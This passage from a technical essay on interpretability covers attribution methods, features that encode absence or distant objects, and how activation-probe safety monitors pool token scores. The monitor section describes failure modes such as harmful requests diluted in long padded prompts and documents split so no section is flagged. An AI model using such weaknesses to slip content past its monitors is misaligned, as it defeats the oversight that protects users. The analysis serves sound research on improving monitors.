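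RISE maps also depend on a technical setting, the grid that determines the size of the hidden areas. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) varied this grid on photographs of manufactured products and scored the maps with a deletion test, which removes the areas ranked most important first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. Lower results are better. A small vision transformer's result was 0.656 with an 8 by 8 grid, 0.989 with 16 by 16 and 0.914 with 32 by 32. The finer grids were tested on fewer images, but a change this large suggests that a single RISE map is not enough to rely on.

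Different attribution methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where two explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, so some disagreement is unavoidable. A method that works on one network may also fail on another. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each network, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformers.

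This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which whisker mattered most, but it is less serious here because the choice between rabbit and lawn is coarse. Sarpong and Commey say that methods often identify the same coarse features but rank them differently. If occlusion, integrated gradients and AttnLRP all highlight the rabbit, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way, because they have different weaknesses. If some highlight the rabbit and others the lawn, the sensible conclusion is that the cause is unknown, and the activation map shouldn't be used to decide between them.

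### Concepts missing from the image

Even a perfect cause map leaves something out, because it can only assign credit to things in the image. A neuron may be active partly because something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this encoded absence. A neuron *j* encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an image *x*, if adding the concept lowers its activity:

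$$f_j(x \text{ with the concept}) < f_j(x \text{ without the concept})$$

A network can build such a neuron by giving it a source of activity that a detector for the concept suppresses through a negative connection. Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with a model of motion detection in flies, in which the output is rightward motion minus leftward motion. Given a video of something moving right, integrated gradients highlights the rightward motion. The output also depends on the absence of leftward motion, but the video contains no leftward motion to highlight.

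The "Elsewhere" concept may combine both relations. In the nine-patch example, a rabbit in the picture raises the unit's activity on the background, while a rabbit under the token itself suppresses it. A cause map for a background token will show only the first effect, because there is no rabbit under that token.

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to standard methods to reveal encoded absences. One is non-target attribution, which explains the score for a class using images of other classes, instead of an image of that class as usual. For example, one could compute a cause map for the "rabbit" score on photographs of foxes. If the foxes' muzzles receive negative credit, this suggests that a fox muzzle lowers the "rabbit" score and that its absence helps a real rabbit photograph. Negative credit can also be noise, so the result needs checking by adding a fox muzzle to a rabbit photograph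 and seeing whether the score falls.

The other change is to feature visualisation, which searches for the input that makes a neuron most active. Because that input will contain as little as possible of whatever suppresses the neuron, Hesse and colleagues also search for the input that minimises the neuron's value before the ReLU turns negative values into zero. For the nine-patch unit, minimising the value at one token would place a rabbit under that token. The same search on a unit that merely signalled a rabbit anywhere in the picture would not favour placing one there, so this method could help identify real negation.

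### Inserting patches that suppress a neuron

Hesse and colleagues tested for encoded absences in three classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images with the highest activity and pasted a small patch into a random corner. They took the suppressing patches from the parts of other images where the channel was least active. These are the average activities:

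| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the activity by a tenth, while a least activating patch lowered it by more than two thirds. Pasting something over the corner therefore doesn't fully explain the larger drop. The ViT-B/16 numbers aren't comparable with the others because Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value of any token for that model instead of an average over the image.

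The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. This result is weaker than it sounds, because under the definition a "concept" can be any set of patterns that lowers a neuron's activity, whether or not a person could name it. Almost any neuron with some negative weights will have such patterns.

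The effect on the model's answers is a better guide to how much absences matter. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted eight of the patches that activated it least around the image's border. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches could also change the answer by adding evidence for another class. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to suppress activity, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches, so absences do affect predictions but don't explain most of the first result.

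An earlier method describes a neuron with a logical NOT when the neuron's activation map avoids a concept. In the VGG19 channels where that method found a NOT, pasting in the supposedly negated concept gave an average activity of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch. So a map that avoids an object is poor evidence that the object suppresses the neuron. Fel and colleagues' preferred reading of "Elsewhere" concepts as "not here" relies on the same kind of map. The comparison doesn't refute their reading, since it concerns a different type of network and averages over the whole image, but it means the rabbit-shaped hole needs its own test.

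### A repair that misses half of the shortcut

An experiment with skin-lesion images shows what can happen when a repair relies on an incomplete explanation. In one public collection, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this correlation by adding a patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

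They then compared three ways of training a classifier. One had no protection against the shortcut. Another used an existing technique that penalises any credit the patch receives for the answer "benign" (presence debiasing). The last also penalised the credit, usually negative, that the same patch receives for the answer "malignant", which is a non-target attribution. The table gives the accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 0.50:

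| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without debiasing, the classifier was almost perfect when the patches were on the benign images, as in training, and almost always wrong when they were on the malignant images instead. Presence debiasing appears to work if one tests only on images without patches. But when the patches were on the malignant images, the debiased classifier recognised just 17% of the malignant lesions. It had largely stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant". An ordinary cause map for a malignant training image could not have revealed this, because the image had no patch to highlight.

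Penalising both kinds of credit raised that 17% to 43%. On images without patches, the classifier then scored 0.81, the same as one trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the model is "largely debiased", which seems generous because it continued to use the patches: its accuracy fell to 0.59 when they switched sides. The extra step helped less in a vision transformer, raising accuracy in the reversed test from 0.56 to 0.60.

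## What goes wrong when a monitor relies on such features?

A monitor is a probe or feature threshold that runs while a model is in use and flags chosen content or behaviour. If it relies on a context-defined feature, it can correctly flag a text but locate the content in the wrong words. This does little harm when someone then reads the whole text. It matters more when the scores determine which sentence a reviewer reads or which words a program deletes.

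### From token scores to one decision

Most monitors first give every token a score $s_j$, often by multiplying its vector by learned weights. They then combine the scores into one number for the whole text, a step called pooling. For a text of $n$ tokens, the common rules include

$$S_{\max} = \max_j s_j, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j, \qquad S_{\text{attention}} = \sum_j a_j s_j$$

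Comparing the maximum score with a threshold flags the text if any token's score exceeds it. In attention pooling, the weights $a_j$ add up to one, and the probe learns which tokens to weight most. A monitor can also use only the last token's score, or average the scores over a short sliding window and take the highest average.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six rules for combining tokens into a single score on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were meant to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention pooling did best overall, slightly ahead of the mean and of a rule that weights tokens by their own scores. The last token did poorly. Taking the maximum makes a probe depend on the single highest-scoring token, but the right label often depends on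 the whole conversation.

Two AI companies have described probes built for production. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a probe to screen exchanges with Claude for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. They trained it on averages over 16 tokens, so that one token with a spuriously high score could not flag a whole text. In use, it keeps a moving average, which is updated at each token:

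$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}$$

The system acts if this average ever crosses the threshold, so in effect it compares the maximum smoothed score with the threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models instead of a probe. That system's training combined the prediction at each token with the highest prediction so far.

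At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Their findings informed the monitors that now run on Gemini. They trained the probes below, and set their thresholds, on short prompts, then also tested them on prompts padded with up to about a million tokens of code:

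| Pooling rule | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean fails on long prompts because it dilutes short requests. A 100-token request contributes only one part in 9,000 to an average over 900,000 tokens. The maximum avoids dilution, but a long text has many more tokens that could score high by accident. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem (1.34% missed, 1.17% flagged), but at 22 times the training cost.

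The failure of the mean also suggests a limit on how far context-defined activity spreads. Some of the harmful requests came at the start of the prompt, so if the probe had responded strongly to "there was a harmful request earlier" at every later token, the mean would have stayed high. It evidently didn't, at least for probes trained on short prompts, so any displaced signal these probes picked up probably faded well before the end of the prompt.

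Other comparisons favour different rules, partly because a probe tends to work best with the rule it was trained for. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and applied them to every token. Using the maximum then lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) According to the paper, this happened because a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to the others. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did worse than the mean. The paper suggests that when positive evidence is rare, training does little to teach a probe which tokens to weight.

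### Detection without location

A monitor can detect a problem without being able to locate it, and this is clearest when the monitor reads only the last token. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested pooling rules for compliance detectors in 20 domains. Reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for the mean. The last token may be just a full stop, and its score can show that the text contains a problem but not where the problem is.

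Averaging over only the response tokens raised the mean's AUROC from 0.853 to 0.932. This makes sense because the prompt tokens can't hold information about a response that comes later.

A monitor that scores every token can mislead readers about where a concept occurs in a text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring each token before averaging makes it possible to draw heatmaps of the scores. But whether the highest-scoring words are the ones that matter depends on what the probe learned, and training often provides no information about location.

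Cunningham and colleagues, for example, labelled whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. Their training objective gives each position a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score and $\tau$ is 1. Equal weights would instead penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of an exchange that becomes harmful halfway through.

Because of the same weighting, training does little to correct a probe whose score peaks in the wrong place. Suppose the smoothed score is 0 at the harmful words and 6 a sentence later. The later position gets about 400 times as much weight ($e^6$ = 403), so raising the score at the harmful words would barely improve the objective. This doesn't mean that the probe's scores usually peak in the wrong place.

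### An email about a missing order

Suppose a company wants to find health information in customers' emails. Its monitor uses a feature that signals "a health condition came up recently". The feature is weak on the name of the condition, which has a feature of its own, and strongest in the sentence that follows. The scores below are invented, and each word or full stop counts as one token:

| Sentence | Tokens | Highest score | Sum of scores |
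|---|---|---|---|
| I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March. | 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| My order has not arrived. | 6 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Please send it to the office. | 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, taking the maximum score correctly flags the email, because its highest score is 0.9. But that score comes from the sentence about the order, which contains no health information. Smoothing the scores with a six-token sliding window doesn't fix this. The six tokens of that sentence average 0.6, so the window would also flag the email and point to the same sentence.

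The mean depends on where the email ends. It is 0.8/8 = 0.10 after the first sentence, 4.4/14 = 0.31 after the second and 5.1/21 = 0.24 after the third. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor would flag the email if the customer stopped after two sentences but not after three. If *n* more tokens follow with an average score of *t*, the mean becomes

$$\frac{5.1 + nt}{21 + n}$$

which moves towards *t* as the email gets longer. For a feature that fades to zero, a longer email is less likely to be flagged. For one that stays at 0.6 after any mention of health, a longer email is more likely to be flagged. In both cases the amount of health information stays the same.

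### Review, redaction and splitting

Nobody seems to have measured how often a deployed monitor's highest scores fall outside the passage that caused the flag. The effects on reviewers and redaction described here are therefore inferences from how context-defined features behave, not reported incidents.

A reviewer who sees only the highlighted sentence, "My order has not arrived", will probably mark the flag as a false alarm, even though it was correct. If the company later uses records of these reviews to adjust the threshold or retrain the probe, it will worsen detection that was working well.

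This problem needn't arise in systems like those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In both designs, a second classifier judges the whole exchange or prompt, depending on the probe's score. The probe only has to select which texts to pass on, and a misplaced peak doesn't affect that selection.

However, when a monitor can stop a response while the model is still writing it, an error in location can delay the stop. Displacement in these models is toward later tokens, so the score may rise only after the user has seen the relevant words. Smoothing adds to the delay. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used for their moving average, the average takes four tokens to rise above 0.9 when the score jumps from 0 to 1. This delay is short compared with the delay from a feature that peaks a full sentence late.

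Redaction depends more than review on where the feature is active. Suppose a program deletes the highest-scoring sentence and runs the monitor again. It first deletes "My order has not arrived". The request to send the parcel now comes directly after the diagnosis, so the feature may become strong there. If it does, the program deletes that sentence too. It has then removed everything except the health information, "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March". The highest score in that sentence is 0.3, so the monitor no longer flags the email.

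Splitting a document can also change the result. Companies often process long documents in sections. If a split falls after the first sentence of the email, the feature's highest score in the first section is 0.3, and the second section contains no diagnosis to activate it. The monitor flags neither section, although it flagged the complete email. Cropping an image can have a similar effect if it removes the object that a background feature depends on. The crop-sensitive CLIP features that Ro and colleagues found are a real but milder example.

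The marker token that begins every text causes a simpler error. If a monitor included this token and scored each text by the maximum activation of Ronge and colleagues' "monetary values" feature, every text would get a high score, whether or not it mentioned money.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers also use a monitor's direction to change what a model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, and ablation removes the activations' component along it. For a context-defined feature, the obvious place to intervene may be wrong.

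Someone who wants the model to ignore the diagnosis in the email might ablate the feature at "epilepsy". The feature is weak there, so this removes little. Ablating it in the next sentence removes more, but later tokens can still attend to "epilepsy" and recover the information. Ablating it at every position avoids having to choose one, but leaves intact the word's own feature, which may also carry the information.

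In Chanin and colleagues' spelling test, attention moves information about a word's first letter to the colon. A researcher who intervened after this step, and only at the word because it seemed the obvious position, could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that information.

A probe with attention pooling learns one vector that determines how much weight each token gets and another that scores the tokens' contents. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses only the scoring vector when it turns such a probe into a steering direction, so the direction leaves out what the probe learned about which tokens to weight. Whether this makes steering less effective is an open question, because the best positions for reading information may not be the best positions for changing it.

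### Do the most active tokens mark the right place?

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, provide the most direct evidence on what a concept's most active tokens can be used for. They call these tokens SuperActivators. They worked mainly with concepts that people had labeled in images and texts, such as objects in photographs and counterclaims in student essays. For many of their tests, they trained a linear probe for each concept on individual tokens.

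They first tested detection, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most positive examples and raises few false alarms. These are the results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
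| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| GoEmotions (online comments) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Across six datasets and several models and types of concept, the maximum did best in 47 of 48 combinations. Detection was usually best when only the top 5% to 10% of tokens within the marked regions exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold included more of the concept's tokens, but also more noise from texts and images without the concept.

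Goldberg and colleagues explain this with a simplified attention head that reads and writes along the concept's direction. If token *i* has score $s_i$, its score in the next layer is

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

Tokens with high scores attend more to other tokens with high scores, so their scores increase more. Suppose one of ten tokens has a score of 2, another has a score of 1, and the other eight have scores of 0, with $\lambda$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.5. After one layer, these scores become 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.39, while the gap between the second token and the other eight grows from 1 to 1.27. Over several layers, this separates a few tokens from the rest. After enough layers, the differences among the high scores become relatively small again, but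 Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen.

This model doesn't explain displacement. Without noise, every gap between tokens grows and the tokens' ranking by activation never changes, so the token that starts most active stays most active. For a signal to begin on a rabbit and end up strongest on the grass, other heads or layers would have to act on it, and the model treats those as noise.

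In the second part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues tried to locate concepts within each input. They used nine attribution methods to find which parts of the input make the model's tokens resemble a target vector. The target was either the concept's global direction, which is the same for every image or text, or the average vector of the SuperActivators in that input. With SHAP, a method that estimates each part's average contribution, switching from the global direction to the SuperActivator average raised the F1 score against the marked regions in COCO from 0.49 to 0.55. With LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of altering the input, the same switch raised the score for essays from 0.32 to 0.40. Across the six main datasets, the SuperActivator average matched or improved the score in 96% of configurations.

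These results support using the maximum for detection, but their implications for location are mixed. The improved maps are cause maps, so they show that the vectors of the most active tokens help to find the concept, not that those tokens lie on it. Goldberg and colleagues also scored plain activation maps for the same probes. These matched the marked regions better than the best attribution maps in COCO (0.65 against 0.55), but worse in Pascal (0.59 against 0.72) and in OpenSurfaces (0.31 against 0.68), where the concepts are materials such as wood and glass.

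The COCO result makes the problem less worrying for monitors, because it shows that an activation map can be a fairly good guide to location. But the probes in that test learned from labels on individual tokens, so training would have penalised a direction that was active on the grass and inactive on the rabbit. No such penalty applies when a monitor is trained on whole-text labels or built from an SAE feature. In a separate test with SAE features, the maximum also lost its advantage over the mean in photographs, with F1 scores on COCO of 0.578 for the maximum and 0.579 for the mean.

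When Goldberg and colleagues measured how active each direction is away from its concept, they also excluded background tokens in images and texts that contain the concept, because self-attention might have carried the concept into them. This is reasonable when measuring how well a direction separates the concept from everything else, but these are the tokens on which a context-defined feature would be active. Counting how many SuperActivators lie outside the marked region in the same annotated data could settle whether the directions for these concepts are strongly active on such tokens.

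## Which checks would catch a mislocated feature?

Counting how many of a feature's most active tokens lie outside a marked object is easy, but the count doesn't explain why they lie there. A grass feature and a feature that signals a rabbit elsewhere in the picture would both be active only on tokens outside the rabbit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to trace the activity back to the input or change the input.

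The checks range from re-examining existing numbers to editing hundreds of photographs, so an audit should start with those that take the least work. Several are published methods, but the object-removal test with its full set of controls is only a proposal, since nobody seems to have run it on SAE features.

### Raw values and average positions

Heatmaps usually scale their colours to the highest value in the picture, so a patch with an activity of 100 can look empty next to patches at 340. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe a DINOv3 feature in bird photographs that they identify as an "Elsewhere" concept. Its map looks empty on the bird, but they note that the feature is also active there, though more weakly than on the background.

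An audit should begin by averaging the feature's raw activity in three places: on the object, elsewhere in the same pictures, and in similar pictures without the object. For example, if Gu and colleagues' feature is just as active in pictures without birds, it could be an ordinary background feature.

Some features depend on position and not on anything in the picture. Fel and colleagues found three features in DINOv2 that are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. To find such features, they averaged each feature's activity at every position over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the result:

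$$H = -\sum_p \pi_p \log_2 \pi_p$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the share of the feature's total activity at position *p*. Over 256 patches, a feature that is equally active everywhere scores 8 bits, and one that activates only at one fixed patch scores 0. A feature that is equally active across the left half and silent elsewhere still scores 7, so the averaged map is worth checking along with the score.

### Shifting the crop by one patch

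Ro and colleagues' Contextual Dependency Score also needs no editing. It measures how much a feature's activity changes when the frame of a photograph shifts slightly.

For each feature, Ro and colleagues take the five images that activate it most. They resize each image to one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then cut one crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the position codes of these shared patches and in the strips at the edges of the picture.

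They then divide each activation map by its total over the shared patches, so that its values add up to one. The earth mover's distance between the two maps is the shortest average distance, in patch widths, that the activity would have to travel to turn one map into the other. For a model with *p* patches along each side, the score is

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}$$

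where $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ are the maps for the two crops of image *m*. CLIP-B/16 has 14 patches per side, so the denominator is 18.4. If all of a feature's activity jumps five patch widths, that image contributes 5/18.4 = 0.27 to the average.

In CLIP-B/16, most features have low scores and the rest form separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues put a cut-off of 0.14 between the two groups, which leaves 7,247 of 24,576 features (29%) in the high-scoring group. The share was 15% for CLIP-L/14 and 32% for its higher-resolution version, but each model had its own cut-off, so these shares are hard to compare.

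The high-scoring features are mainly active on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activity was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other tokens. The score is therefore a good way to find scattered features without judging maps by eye, which Han and colleagues had to do.

Ro and colleagues also removed each group's contribution from the tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. These are the results for CLIP-B/16:

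| Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.82% | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| High-scoring | 75.54% | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| Low-scoring | 64.86% | 11.65 | 0.948 |

Segmentation and depth estimation require local detail, so these results support the view that the low-scoring features carry it. But the low-scoring group is more than twice as large, and removing any group of that size might do similar damage. Removing a random group with the same total activity would be a useful comparison. The classification result also varies by model. In the higher-resolution CLIP-L/14, removing the low-scoring features raised accuracy from 80.69% to 82.89%.

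The score would miss a stable "Elsewhere" concept. When the frame shifts by one patch, the rabbit is still in the picture and the feature stays active on the same lawn around it. The two maps match, so the distance between them is close to zero. Even if the activity halved everywhere, dividing by the total would hide the change.

Ro and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a feature is tied closely to local content. This would be wrong for an "Elsewhere" concept, which depends on distant content but has a steady activation map, and for a feature tied to one position in the frame. The latter moves by one patch diagonally relative to the picture's content, which gives a score of 1/13 = 0.08, well below the cut-off. The check is therefore useful only when the score is high, which is a reason to distrust the activation map.

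### Comparing activation and cause inside the object

The next check compares a cause map with an outline of the object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses two measures to compare attribution maps with object outlines in computer-generated scenes. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that falls inside the object. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's N brightest pixels that lie inside the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object.

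Both measures normally score a map that explains a model's answer. The proposal here is to apply the first one to both maps of a single feature. For an object that covers the patches *M*, the two shares are

$$S_{\text{active}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} z_k(p, x)}{\sum_p z_k(p, x)}, \qquad S_{\text{cause}} = \frac{\sum_{q \in M} |A_k(q, p^*)|}{\sum_q |A_k(q, p^*)|}$$

where $p^*$ is one of the feature's most active tokens. In idealised cases, the results for a rabbit on grass would be:

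| What the feature represents | Share of activity on the rabbit | Share of cause on the rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |
| Grass with a rabbit nearby | 0 | ½ |
| A rabbit somewhere else in the picture | 0 | 1 |

The cause map should explain one token at a time. If it explained the total activity of a feature for "grass with a rabbit nearby", the grass's half of the credit would be spread so thinly over many patches that it would be hard to tell from noise. The rabbit would then look brightest in both of the last two rows.

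Both shares have to be compared with the fraction of the image the object fills. If the rabbit fills 30 of 256 patches, a map with no pattern would put about 12% of its total there. A scattered feature will usually have an activity share near this baseline and a cause share well above it.

The cause share also depends on the attribution method. Kim and colleagues used a similar measure for maps explaining a ResNet-50's class scores on 752 photographs with outlined objects. The average share inside the object ranged from 0.33 to 0.58 across methods, although the network and photographs were the same. Object size matters too. In one comparison in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, integrated gradients had an average rank accuracy of 0.53 overall and 0.65 for objects larger than 1,000 pixels.

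A cause share of 0.5 could mean that the feature depends partly on the grass, or that the method spreads credit too widely. Running the same method on a few ordinary rabbit features shows how high the share gets when the cause is known. Insertion tests can help choose between attribution methods, but they don't show that a feature needs the rabbit.

### Removing the object and keeping the patch

To test that, one can adapt the physiologists' identical-edge experiment. Choose a patch of lawn where the feature is active, leave its pixels alone and remove the rabbit. If $z_1$ is the feature's activity at that patch with the rabbit present and $z_2$ its activity without it, then

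$$\text{index} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 + z_2}$$

This index has the same form as the border ownership index. For the "Elsewhere" unit in the nine-patch example, activity falls from 0.57 to 0, so the index is 0.57/0.57 = 1. A plain grass detector might stay at 0.5 in both versions, so its index would be 0/1 = 0. A negative index means that the object lowers the activity, so the unit encodes the object's absence. For instance, if activity rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the rabbit disappears, the index is −0.4/0.8 = −0.5.

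The index doesn't measure the size of the effect. A feature that falls from 0.01 to 0 also scores 1, so $z_1$ should appear next to the index. Averaging $z_1$ and $z_2$ over many photographs before dividing is also better, because otherwise a few photographs with almost no activity can dominate the result.

SAEs add another complication because they set weak features to zero. A lawn token might still contain a weak signal after the rabbit is gone, but the index would be 1 if that signal had dropped below the threshold. Comparing the feature's strength before the threshold is applied avoids this. Those values can be negative, which makes the ratio meaningless, so in that case one should report the difference instead.

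### Controls for the edit

An index of 1 doesn't prove that the feature signals a rabbit elsewhere. A feature for "grass with a rabbit nearby" would have the same score, and so would a feature that any edit disrupts. Three further edits help to separate the possibilities. The table shows the ideal index for each edit, with the original photograph as $z_1$ and the edited one as $z_2$:

| Edit | Grass | Grass with a rabbit nearby | Rabbit elsewhere | Any animal elsewhere |
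|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out the rabbit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint out an equal area of lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the rabbit with a cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace all the grass with sand | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Painting out an equal area of lawn shows how much the editing itself affects the feature's activation. The area should have the same shape as the rabbit and be about as far from the tested patch. This control also corrects for a selection effect, because almost any change will slightly lower a feature's activation in patches chosen for being where it is most active. If painting out the rabbit gives an index of 0.30 and painting out lawn gives 0.25, the rabbit itself accounts for little of the effect. Hesse and colleagues included random patches in their insertion experiment for a similar reason.

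Replacing the rabbit with a cat tests whether the feature is specific to rabbits. If the feature stays active, "rabbit" is too narrow a label, and replacing the rabbit with a chair or a football would show whether "animal" is too narrow as well.

The last edit keeps the rabbit and changes the background, including the tested patch. It is the only one of the four that shows whether the feature responds to "grass with a rabbit nearby" or "a rabbit elsewhere", and so whether it really depends on the background. Changing the grass to sand isn't enough, because the feature might respond to any natural ground. Also trying snow and a kitchen floor would make the test stricter.

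To test whether the feature means "not here", which none of these edits shows, one can paste a second rabbit over the tested patch and leave the first where it was. In the nine-patch example, the unit's activity at that patch drops from 0.57 to 0, while the activity of a unit without the term $-2r$ rises slightly, from 0.57 to 0.64. Pasting a cat there instead would show whether the drop is specific to rabbits. As with the rabbit-shaped holes, the SAE's limit on active features could cause the drop by itself, so one should again measure activity before that limit is applied.

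All these tests have to fill the hole left by the rabbit, and whatever fills it can affect the result. A grey rectangle brings back missingness bias. Inpainting programs, which fill the hole with plausible scenery, can leave the rabbit's shadow on the grass, and they add new content, such as a bush, a burrow or another animal. The shadow might keep a feature active after the edit, or the new content might make it disappear.

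Using two different fills helps because they are unlikely to add the same content. Another option is to avoid fills by using photos from camera traps, which photograph wildlife from a fixed position and often record the same clearing with and without an animal. Pairs taken minutes apart have nearly identical backgrounds and natural shadows, although the light may change.

A third option adapts the shifted crops by cutting two crops at the same scale from a wide photograph. Both contain the tested patch, but only one contains the rabbit. Neither crop has any artificial pixels. The patch's position code changes between them, so the control is a pair of crops shifted by the same distance that both contain the rabbit. This is probably the best first version of the test because it needs no editing software.

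### Steering a feature and drawing the result

Another way to find out what a feature represents is to change its strength and look at the consequences. Gu and colleagues do this by turning the altered tokens back into a picture. For feature *k* at patch *p*, they compute

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k(p)\, d_k$$

where $h_p$ is the patch's vector, $d_k$ is the feature's direction and $\gamma$ sets the new strength. A value of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the token unchanged and 4 makes the feature four times as strong. They change only the smallest group of patches that holds 80% of the feature's activity, with a minimum of four. The altered tokens pass through the last layer of the model, and a separate decoder draws an image from them.

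In one example, the images that most strongly activate a feature all show birds with pale tail feathers, so the feature could represent the tail's colour, its pose or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turns the tail white in the reconstruction, which suggests that it represents colour.

To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature. It then had to guess which of two new images would activate the feature more. They tested 1,000 features per dataset and model, with five pairs of images each, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv3:

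| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most active images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The reconstructions raised accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars. On ImageNet they lowered it, by 3.3 points when added to the most active images alone and by 0.7 points when the least active images were shown too. Showing the least active images was more useful than adding reconstructions, and it takes almost no extra effort. It should be especially useful for mislocated features, since a photograph of an empty lawn among the least active images would immediately cast doubt on the label "grass".

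The benchmark can't show how well the method works for "Elsewhere" concepts, because Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activity on the background. When they steered the feature they identify as an "Elsewhere" concept, nearly the whole image changed. That feature was also the largest contributor to each of the three class-token features they illustrate in detail, in one case with a score of 79, compared with 25 for the next feature. A strong contribution shows that the model uses the feature, but it doesn't show that a bird caused the feature to activate.

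A reconstruction can also misrepresent the feature itself. Gu and colleagues fed the new images back into the model to check whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in 64.4% of cases when they steered a single patch-token feature, and in 87.0% when they steered a class-token feature through a combination of patch features.

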